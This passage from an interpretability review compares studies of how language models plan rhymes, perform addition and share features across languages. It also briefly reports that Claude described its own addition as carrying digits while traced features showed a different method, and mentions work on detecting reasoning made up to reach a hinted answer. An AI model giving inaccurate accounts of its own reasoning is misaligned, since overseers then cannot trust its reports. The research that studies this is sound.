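For each test line, the team sampled 50 versions of the second line. In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model had rhymed correctly. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma-3 1B and Llama-3.2 3B, which were among the weakest at rhyming. For each model and pair of families, the team reported results from the layer and position where steering worked best, which somewhat inflates the figures.

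An outside attempt to repeat this had mixed results. Jacopin tried the method on three of the 23 models, always at a layer about 80% of the way through. In Llama-3.2 3B, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%, with six lines changing, which implies a test of about twenty lines. In Gemma-2 2B, at a lower multiplier, the share rose by 20 percentage points. The steering vectors also differed greatly in length, from 4 in Llama-3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma-2 2B, so the same multiplier may not steer different models equally strongly. Jacopin's fixed layer was a less favourable test than the search by Maar and colleagues, but his results are a reason not to rank models by how well they respond to steering.

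### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

A changed rhyme is evidence of forward planning. Maar and colleagues test backward planning with a method they call regeneration. They remove the last word of a finished second line and have the model complete the line without seeing the first one. For "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the model receives only "And stood for years, enduring every", which doesn't indicate that the line should rhyme with "brick". If the model still ends the line with an "-ick" word more often than chance, the words before the ending must favour that rhyme.

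The chance baseline was the average rate at which the model produced the other rhyme families. All 23 models exceeded it. Steered lines also led to the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

A model could pass this test without planning its rhyme. If the first line ends in "king", the second is likely to be about royalty, which makes "ring" a more likely ending whether or not the model has planned it. Steering partly answers this objection because it leaves the text of the first line unchanged. However, the steering vector may carry meaning as well as sound, since rhyming words such as "light" and "bright" can also be related in meaning.

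*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports no strong backward planning in Qwen-3, although the family passes Maar and colleagues' regeneration test. For that paper, Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the ending, so a strong push towards the new rhyme could hide the influence of the middle words. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, which lets even a slight influence show up. A model whose middle words slightly favour the rhyme would pass the regeneration test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

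Regeneration doesn't measure how far ahead the influence reaches either. If a model looks up the rhyme when three words remain, "every" may be enough to make "trick" likely. Maar and colleagues therefore also compared the steered and unsteered predictions at each word of the second line. In one couplet by Gemma-3 27B, the most likely word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all", but the probabilities as a whole shifted strongly only at a later comma. The point where the predictions diverge depends much less on model size than the other measures do.

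### Nouns and their articles

Maar and colleagues also tested planning on questions whose answers need "a" or "an". They paired nouns of the same kind, one starting with a vowel and one with a consonant, such as "eye" and "heart". For each noun, they built a steering vector from 13 questions that suggest the noun and tested the vector on five other questions. They wrote seven neutral questions per pair, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale".

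Steering at the end of the question made the target noun more frequent and also changed the article the model writes before it. Steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common in all 23 models. Steering worked better on neutral questions than on questions that strongly suggested one noun, where it brought the other noun up to only a fraction of its usual frequency.

The article result is less conclusive than it looks. Every pair contrasts a noun that starts with a vowel sound with one that starts with a consonant sound, so the vector contains the difference between "an" and "a" as well as the difference between the nouns. The model could take the article directly from the vector and then choose a noun that fits.

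A small experiment on Gemma-3 27B addressed a similar worry about verbs. The questions had the form "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer had to begin with "Now there". The team steered the model at the question mark from the answer 3 to the answer 1. On the keys question, the model then wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the team typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering vector must have carried information about the number.

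The average effect was weaker than in that example. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" and "1" only about 9% of the time each. In the other direction, from 1 to 3, it changed the verb in 53% of cases and never changed the number. There, the vector seems to have carried information only about the verb, which is the alternative explanation the experiment was meant to exclude.

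### The last word and the line break

All 23 models respond to steering at the last word of the first line, usually in their lower layers. Only Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B also respond clearly to steering at the newline, in their middle layers and slightly less strongly. The newline effect appears in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of these two models, so instruction tuning did not create it.

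Maar and colleagues also steered with the "-ight" feature of Gemma-2 9B described in the previous section. At the newline, they added the feature's direction and subtracted the direction of a similar feature for "-eep" words. When the first line ended in "weep", the model produced an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. Activity at the newline can therefore control the rhyme in this model. As usual with steering, the team had to tune the strength by hand.

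To find out how the rhyme gets from the newline into the second line, the team examined the attention heads of Gemma-2 9B. The researchers chose points in the second line where steering strongly changed the next word. For the couplet about the house of "reddish brick", the choice was between "every trick" and "sun and rain". They measured the gap between the logits of the two continuations without steering, with steering, and when only two heads took the values they have under steering:

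$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{gap}_{\text{two heads}} - \text{gap}_{\text{unsteered}}}{\text{gap}_{\text{steered}} - \text{gap}_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

For the brick couplet, the gap was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 for the two heads, so the two heads recovered 89% of the effect. In three other couplets they recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. In the 66% case the gap stayed negative, so the model still preferred its original ending. Four chosen couplets are enough to show that these heads matter, but not to estimate how much of the effect they usually account for.

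Throughout the second line, the heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they affect the next word at only a few points, usually near the end of the line. This timing resembles the mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, where the model retrieves the rhyme sound when the line is almost over.

In Gemma-3 27B, the researchers blocked attention to the last word, to the newline, or to both. With both blocked, the model did poorly on the task. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and did well on regeneration, though it scored best on regeneration when it could attend to both. The newline therefore helps the model but isn't essential.

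### Rhyme information that most models do not use

Ma and Rui began by asking whether the rhyme can be read from a model's activity. A linear probe takes the vector $\mathbf{h}$ from one position and layer and predicts a later word:

$$f(\mathbf{h}) = \text{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training sets $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. The probes were trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the word the model would rhyme with, and tested on 200 more. On ordinary text, probes that looked eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes at the newline did far better at predicting the rhyming word, although it was also about eight tokens ahead on average.

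The signal grew with model size. Ma and Rui measured it as the largest gap in accuracy between probes at the newline and probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models up to 8B, the 95% confidence interval for the gap included zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap.

The researchers point out that attention can carry a rhyme to the newline even if no later computation uses it, so they turned to activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, using words of similar meaning: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, fright and fear. Both prompts in a pair begin the second line with the same words, such as "when suddenly they". For example, the researchers ran the model on the "doom" prompt, replaced the vector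 at one position and layer with the one from the "dread" prompt, and counted how often the line then rhymed with "dread". They sampled 20 completions for each pair.

Gemma-3 27B behaved differently from all the other models. Replacing the last word's vector in the early layers changed the rhyme, but this stopped working around layer 30. At about the same depth, replacing the newline's vector began to work, reaching a peak rate of 0.63 at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, in which the position that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. The 95% confidence interval for the peak runs from 0.48 to 0.78, and the rates for individual pairs range from 0.40 to 0.90. The interval comes from resampling the five pairs, since twenty completions of the same prompt are not independent.

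They also replaced the vectors in all layers at once. The table shows how often the rhyme followed the replacement in some of the larger models, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 63% (53–72) | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% (83–94) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |

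The intervals in this table are too narrow because they treat the 100 completions as independent. Even allowing for that, the difference between Gemma-3 27B and the rest is far too large to be sampling noise.

The more serious limitation is that five pairs of near-synonyms are too few to represent rhyme in general. A second experiment addresses much of this problem. The researchers steered the largest model of each family with mean-difference vectors, using 100 training lines for each of ten rhyme families. Steering Gemma-3 27B at the newline in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases. Steering at the newline had no visible effect in Qwen-3 32B or Llama-3.1 70B.

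### Five heads that bring the rhyme to the newline

Ma and Rui also looked for the attention heads that move the rhyme to the newline in Gemma-3 27B. Replacing one head's output at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by their attention from the newline to the last word, and replaced the highest-ranked ones together. Replacing up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five, in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of completions.

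These heads might have picked up the difference from somewhere other than the last word, so the researchers used path patching, a stricter method. They changed only the last word's vector, recorded what the five heads then wrote at the newline, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The rhyme changed in 57% of completions, which is 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the whole vector. Sets of randomly chosen heads had no effect. The rate fell to 47% with ten heads instead of five, and to 32% with fifteen.

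The 90% figure is less precise than it appears. Its confidence interval extends beyond 100%, and the researchers chose the number five because it gave the highest rate on the same five prompt pairs.

The five heads carry the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline, whereas the two heads in Gemma-2 9B carry it from the end of that line to the words of the second. Together the findings outline a complete route, but its two halves come from different models.

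### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Steering at the last word is close to editing the prompt so that "brick" becomes "pain". In some of their examples, Ma and Rui replaced the vector at the last word in the first few layers, where it probably still represents little more than the word itself. As with the rhyme features in Qwen-3, the changed rhyme shows only that the model takes its rhyme from that word, which a model that improvises would also do.

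Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating a representation at an earlier position that encodes properties of a later word. Under this definition, the representation at the last word of the first line counts as planning, because that word's sound determines the later rhyme. Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour as conditioning on the rhyme word. Based on the steering results alone, Ma and Rui's description is safer, because the results fit a model that retrieves the sound from the first line when it produces the rhyme.

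Steering at the newline is better evidence. A line break has no sound, so the model must have computed any rhyme information found there before it started the second line. If changing this information changes the rhyme, the model is using something it had prepared. But it may only have copied the sound to a convenient place, without choosing a word or arranging the line to suit one.

The claim that planning starts at 1B therefore rests on the regeneration and article tests. They support a limited kind of planning, where the coming rhyme or noun slightly influences the words just before it. This is consistent with Qwen-3 14B sometimes preparing phrases such as "in the night". The tests don't show that a 1B model plans the ending of a line when it begins the line.

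Model size does not explain which models use the newline. Gemma-2 9B uses it, while the larger Gemma-3 12B, Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B do not. Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3 27B uses it, but they did not test Gemma-2, so the two results do not conflict. Tokenisation does not explain the difference either. Gemma-3 splits a comma and the line break after it into separate tokens, while Qwen-3 and Llama-3 merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and still ignore the newline. It is not yet known what distinguishes the two models that use it.

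### The rhyme studies side by side

In the first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), which predates the paper in the previous section, Jacopin reported replicating Claude's planning site in two small models. Jacopin withdrew the claim about the location in a July 2026 correction, because the effective position in the small models was the last token before the rhyme, whereas in Claude it was the newline.

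| Study | Models | Method | Position tested | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs and feature steering | Each token of one couplet; planned-word features in 25 poems | The line ends in the injected word, and the words before it adapt | Plans a word at the newline |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | Autoencoder features and steering | Each step of one couplet | Suppressing a feature for the later word changes the words before it and removes that word | Improvises |
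| Jacopin, April | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B | Cross-layer transcoder steering | Each token of a poem that lacks only its last word | The injected word becomes likely | Effect only just before the rhyme |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Transcoder graphs and steering | End of the first line | The rhyme changes, and the words before it make the new rhyme easier to reach | Forward planning at 8B and 14B, no strong backward planning |
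| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Mean-difference steering | Last word and newline | The rhyme changes, and the line leads to it without the first line | Planning in all; newline clearly effective in two |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Probes and patching | Last word, newline and nearby tokens | The rhyme follows the replaced vector | Newline used only in Gemma-3 27B |
| Jacopin, September | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-3 0.6B | Cross-layer transcoder steering; patching in Gemma | Newline, with the last line still to write | The line ends in the new rhyme | No effect on the rhyme |

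Jacopin's April paper offers no support for a plan at the newline, so it doesn't count as a replication of that claim. The peak it found at the end of the prompt is also partly generic. In his September study, Jacopin injected random transcoder features and found that they too had their greatest effect on the next word at the last token, in 10 of 10 draws for Gemma-2 2B and 9 of 10 for Llama-3.2 1B. An intervention there has the most direct path to the output. That explanation does not apply to Claude, where the effective position was several words before the rhyme.

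The negative results in models of up to 2.6B parameters are little evidence against the claim that Claude plans its rhymes at the line break, because small models may just lack the ability. These results include Nainani and colleagues' single couplet and Jacopin's steering and patching at the newline. The Qwen-3 results are more informative because they include an account of how a model can rhyme by looking back near the end of the line. Three methods gave consistent results in this family: the transcoder graphs trace the rhyme to the end of the first line, mean-difference steering works mainly at the last word, and patching works there but not at the newline. In Llama-3.1 70B, too, patching works only at the last word. A large model can evidently rhyme without a plan at the line break, so Claude's ability to rhyme is no evidence that it has one, and the claim has to rest on the interventions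 in Claude.

The strongest outside support comes from Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. Both have a site at the same place in the poem as Claude's, and two teams found the one in Gemma-3 27B without using a transcoder. The newline effect in Claude is therefore less likely to be an artefact of cross-layer transcoders. These experiments do not confirm the "rabbit" part of the claim, because they changed a whole family of rhymes.

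Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards a single word. They built newline vectors from a handful of first lines that strongly suggest "night" or "light", and applied them to a line ending in "tight". This shifted the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. Their one test line ended in a sound with many common rhymes, and they measured only the last word. Ma and Rui supplied the opening words of the second line themselves, so their experiment could not have shown a model adapting the opening to the rhyme. A test much closer to what Lindsey and colleagues reported would use Gemma-3 27B and a first line whose ending limits the possible rhymes as much as "grab it" does, and would check whether the whole second line changes to suit the chosen word.

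## Addition and number comparison

There are only 10,000 addition problems that use two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers can run a model on all of them and compare any account of its method with the full set of answers. This makes addition a good test of whether the attribution graph for one prompt shows how a model handles a whole task.

### Two routes to 95

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. One route in the graph estimates the sum, with a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feeding a feature for sums near 92. Another route finds the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed a feature for that combination, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Because 95 is the number nearest 92 that ends in 5, the two results together give the answer without any step carrying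 a 1.

The researchers use the term "lookup-table feature" for a feature that represents a particular combination of inputs, such as 6 and 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table. To test the graph, they set each group of features to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. Claude then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, where the same logic would predict 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

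Claude described its method differently. When asked how it got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer of 95 in that conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. This part of the claim rests on one exchange. The outside studies of addition examine how models calculate, but do not compare this with how models describe their calculations.

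Some evidence suggests that the lookup features work beyond this one sum. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in lists of academic references. For example, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Numbers on a helix

A month before Anthropic's papers, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) published *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, which gives a different-looking account of addition. They started from how models represent numbers and used no transcoders. GPT-J 6B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of all 10,000 sums right.

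When they compared GPT-J's vectors for successive numbers, they found components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and one that grows steadily. They described the vector for a number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

where the periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. With a single period, the point for $a$ would go round a circle while climbing steadily, which gives the helix its name. With four periods, there are four circles that share one line.

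On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $360° \times a/T$, ignoring full turns. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, like turning the hand of a clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. The table shows the steps for 36 + 59.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | What it shows about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
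| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is about 95 |

The last circle alone could identify 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circles with shorter periods rule out these errors, because neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

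The model has sines and cosines to work with and no angles, so it needs a formula such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For the circle with period 10, this gives $(-0.81)(0.81) - (-0.59)(-0.59) \approx -1$, which is the cosine of 180°, the angle that represents the digit 5.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by changing the first number in a sum, patching in a vector for the original number, and measuring how much the logit of the original answer rose. The original number's whole vector raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, and the nine-term fitted helix alone raised it by 7.21. The nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than those nine directions, so GPT-J probably represents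 more about a number than the helix captures.

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers to the last word of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs use it to produce the answer. They could not isolate the trigonometric step, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. The evidence that these models represent numbers as a helix is therefore stronger than the evidence that they add by trigonometry.

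This account has a lot in common with the one for Claude. The circle with period 10 plays the same role as the last-digit route, and the line and the longest period represent the approximate size. Anthropic's researchers noticed the similarity and saw their features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method, but added that some important ones, such as features for numbers that start with 9, can't be described naturally in terms of circles.

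### How a circle becomes a table

Lindsey and colleagues concede in the joint report that transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations, using addition as the example. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix, while attribution graphs of the same task show lookup-table features. According to the report, the training objective encourages transcoders to preserve information but not geometry.

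A small calculation shows why a transcoder may learn a lookup table. Suppose the digits 0 to 9 sit at equal distances on a circle of radius 1, and a transcoder has to reproduce these ten points. Its activations can't be negative, so one solution is four features that point right, up, left and down. The digit 1, at 36°, then needs 0.81 of "right" and 0.59 of "up", a total activity of 1.40. The average over all ten digits is 1.26. Another solution is a lookup table of ten features, one pointing at each digit, where only the matching feature is active, at strength 1. Both solutions reproduce the points perfectly, but training favours the ten narrow features because the penalty on their activity is lower.

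The effect occurs in practice, at least for sparse autoencoders, which have the same kind of penalty. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on points from a circle could slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more, narrower features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds the same pattern in curved structures from real activations. Each feature responds to one stretch of the curve, neighbouring features overlap, and only the whole group preserves the shape.

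The ten narrow features still preserve the circle, since together they point at its ten places. But a graph shows features as separate boxes, and only one or two of the ten are active on any one sum. A reader sees "the sum ends in 5" and nothing that places 5 between 4 and 6.

The form of a transcoder feature also favours tables, as Anthropic's researchers showed. When one part of a feature's total input depends on the first number and another on the second, that total, $f$, must satisfy

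$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A transcoder feature for "the sum is 5" should fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Because the feature reads its input linearly, its inputs on those two problems add up to the same total as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it also wrongly fires on at least one of the latter. No single feature can therefore compute the sum directly from the two numbers, and the transcoder needs an intermediate layer of lookup features for combinations of numbers. This argument does not apply to Llama's neurons, because each one multiplies two separate readings of its input. Some of the lookup features in a graph of Llama could therefore come from the transcoder rather than the model.

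### Lookup rules or an algorithm

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on arithmetic into two camps. One holds that models run an algorithm, such as the Clock, and the other that they rely on a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that together favour the right answer. Nikankin and co-authors argued for heuristics in 2024 using the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark later found the Clock, so the disagreement isn't due to a difference between models.

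*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), three of whose authors also signed the joint report, comes closest to a resolution. It tests Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base 10, gets 14, and later converts 14 into February. Language models represent the months in a circle, but Llama does not do this calculation by moving six places around it, which is a reason for caution about the helix too.

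To show that sums and months share a mechanism, the team looked for a subspace of at most 16 directions in the activity at the last word that carries the result. When they copied the activity in this subspace from the sum 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, weekdays and hours, the answer followed the copied sum in at least 40% of cases. When they copied from months into sums, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never named a month. Even when the copied activity came from questions that Llama had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. Llama had therefore often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

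They then looked for the neurons responsible, in the MLP of layer 18. For each neuron they calculated how much of its output falls in the subspace:

$$\omega = \frac{\|R\,d\|}{\|d\|}$$

Here $d$ is the direction the neuron writes and $R$ projects it onto the subspace. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4 for addition. Switching them off cut Llama's accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

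The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the outputs add up to a vector that points to the correct position on that group's circle. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifted towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. On questions about the time, another neuron responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and the interval leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

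That neuron is in effect a lookup-table entry for 0 + 1 in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 5. It is also part of a general method, since the same neurons are used for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours, and none of them stores a particular fact like 36 + 59 = 95. Whether Llama uses rules or an algorithm therefore depends partly on whether we describe a single neuron or the group. Claude's last-digit route is similarly general. Its feature for the last digits 6 and 9 covers 36 + 59, 16 + 89 and 98 other pairs of numbers below 100. The features for approximate sizes look more like a true lookup table, because each covers only a small range of nearby numbers.

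Feucht and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism exists outside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama reads each number up to 999 as one token, whereas Gemma-2 9B reads numbers digit by digit, so it must have extra steps for combining the digits. Steering the result along the circles required ten times the normal strength, which suggests to Feucht and colleagues that these features may not fully override later computation.

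### A test where the answer is known

Researchers who trace Claude have no independent account of its mechanisms to compare a graph with, but such an account exists for one small task in GPT-2 Small. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how this model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. They found MLP neurons that suppress two-digit years below the starting year and promote those above it.

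Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* checked whether cross-layer transcoders would recover this mechanism. The team trained a set of 589,824 features and built a graph for the sentence about 1711. From the graph it took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten likeliest next tokens. It then ran the model on about 100 versions of the sentence, one for each starting year, and calculated how much each feature promoted or suppressed every possible end year. The effect of feature $f$ on end year $t$ is

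$$\left\langle a_f \sum_{i \ge \ell} W_{\text{dec},f}^{\ell \to i},\ W^U_t \right\rangle$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's activation, the sum collects everything it writes to its own layer $\ell$ and later ones, and $W^U_t$ is the direction that raises the logit of $t$. The table gives a selection of the features that the team picked out as clear or interesting.

| Starting years to which the feature responds | Effect on the end year |
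|---|---|
| Nearly all | Promotes years above 12, most strongly those above 60 |
| Nearly all | Promotes years above about 15 and suppresses earlier ones |
| 6 to 14 | Promotes years from 10 to about 30 and suppresses later ones |
| 11 only | Promotes years around 11 |
| Below 27 | Promotes early years and suppresses later ones |
| Odd years | Promotes even years and suppresses odd ones |

The first two features favour a late year whatever the starting year, so they would support an end in 1762 for a war that began in 1790. They have no clear equivalent in the rule that Hanna and co-authors found, where the effect depends on the starting year. The features for 6 to 14 and for 11 depend so narrowly on the starting year that they resemble entries in a lookup table, and Goodfire suspects that other prompts would reveal many more like them. The feature for early years pushes in the wrong direction,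 though it ranked 14th of 137 in influence.

The parity feature is the most surprising. It ranked 6th of 146 for the end year 20, even though whether a year is odd or even has nothing to do with whether it is later. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons" or "right or wrong". Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites that also applies to odd and even numbers. That is possible, but Goodfire did not intervene on the feature, so its influence in the graph is the only evidence that GPT-2 uses it here.

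The comparison does not prove the transcoder wrong. Hanna and co-authors selected their neurons by combining results from many prompts, whereas Goodfire selected its features from one prompt. Goodfire suggests that combining prompts might remove the distracting features. Many features also looked different depending on the method. The one for starting year 11, for example, is active before small numbers in all sorts of text. The scoring method was also designed for components that write to the model once, but a cross-layer feature writes many times.

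Llama's 28 neurons provide a second known answer, and this test included interventions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders for the same layer of the same model. Their addition features write in directions close to those of individual neurons, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. Switching off 87 of these features cut accuracy on sums from about 94% to 30.6%, while switching off the neurons cut it to 23.6%. The transcoders evidently found the right part of the network, although they needed about three times as many units to describe it. This counts against the suspicion that sparse training invents its addition features. However, the test covers only one layer, and Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders may behave differently.

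### One sum and the rule for all sums

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" and point out that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes $x + y$. This limit applies to both the Claude and GPT-2 graphs, and a better transcoder would not remove it. A single sum is compatible with many rules. The table shows four rules that would explain why a feature is active on 36 + 59, and what each predicts for other sums.

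| Rule | 36 + 59 = 95 | 40 + 55 = 95 | 46 + 59 = 105 | 37 + 60 = 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is 95 | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| One number ends in 6, the other in 9 | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| The sum ends in 5 | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |
| The sum is odd | Active | Active | Active | Active |

To choose between such rules, Anthropic's researchers used the graph along with plots of each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums. In these plots, a feature that depends on the total appears as diagonal lines, and one that depends on the last digits appears as a regular grid. For their 18-layer research model, they also mapped the connections among 2,931 features that matter for two-digit addition, using only the part of each connection that stays the same from prompt to prompt. The labels "ends in 5" and "6 and 9" are therefore better supported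 than they would be by one graph. The claim that Claude combines a size route with a last-digit route is also better supported than the claims about its poems, because no such complete set of cases exists for poems.

Running many prompts also shows where an explanation stops working. When Feucht and colleagues left only the 28 neurons in layer 18 active, most of the new mistakes came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that they had missed some neurons with long periods. Goodfire's heatmaps of each feature's effects for every starting year showed that some features favour late years regardless of the start. On the 1711 prompt alone, those features would have seemed to follow a greater-than rule. The helix became visible only when Kantamneni and Tegmark analysed the vectors for hundreds of numbers together, because the vector for a single number doesn't look like a circle.

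The joint report suggests automatically merging graphs from many prompts, or training new kinds of replacement model that preserve the relationships between inputs. Both approaches would need a family of prompts that vary in the right way. That family is obvious for addition, but it is much less clear which prompts belong with a request for a poem or a medical diagnosis, and choosing them already requires a guess about the rule the model follows. A graph of one prompt requires no such guess, and this is how Goodfire found a parity feature that nobody had been looking for.

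## Shared language circuits, known names and unfaithful reasoning

Outsiders have tested the three remaining claims about Claude much less than the claim about addition. Two substantial studies examine whether languages share circuits, but neither repeats Anthropic's main experiment. The only direct follow-up on familiar names covered here is a forum post that looks at a handful of names. For reasoning made up to reach a hinted answer, researchers have built detectors that rely on circuit tracing but have not rerun the original test.

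### One question in three languages

According to Lindsey and colleagues, when Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, its computation has three separate parts: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer. Features that respond in many languages handle the first two. Other features, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French text, track the language.

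Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. So the influence of the shared features varied by language.

The swaps provide better evidence. The researchers replaced the "antonym" features on all three prompts with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, also from English, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The synonym swap needed up to six times the features' normal strength, but it began to work at about four times in every language, as one would expect if the languages share a mechanism.

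The claim that languages share circuits would be weaker if the middle-layer features were mostly different for each language, or if features taken from English changed the answer only in English. The shared features would also not be language-independent if they were really English features and the model was translating into English and back. Lindsey and colleagues reject that account for Claude, although they find that English acts as the default output language.

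### Outside evidence on shared languages

The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues includes a graph of Gemma-2 2B for the French version of the prompt. A graph for one language is weak evidence for a claim about what several languages share, whatever features the graph contains.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, compared English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained small models from scratch, varying the share of English in the training text from 90% to 20%, then trained cross-layer transcoders for them. Their larger models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. They also included Llama-3.2 1B.

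For each feature $f$, they counted how many short passages in each language activated it, and turned the counts into shares $p_l$. The multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. Llama-3.2 1B showed the same pattern, which matches what Lindsey and colleagues found when they compared Claude's features on translated paragraphs.

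The most useful test used a model trained on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its score also peaked in the middle layers, so shared features do not require English as an intermediary. Harrasse and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that sharing is a property of the architecture, since their four-layer models did not show the pattern and the largest model they examined has only about a billion parameters.

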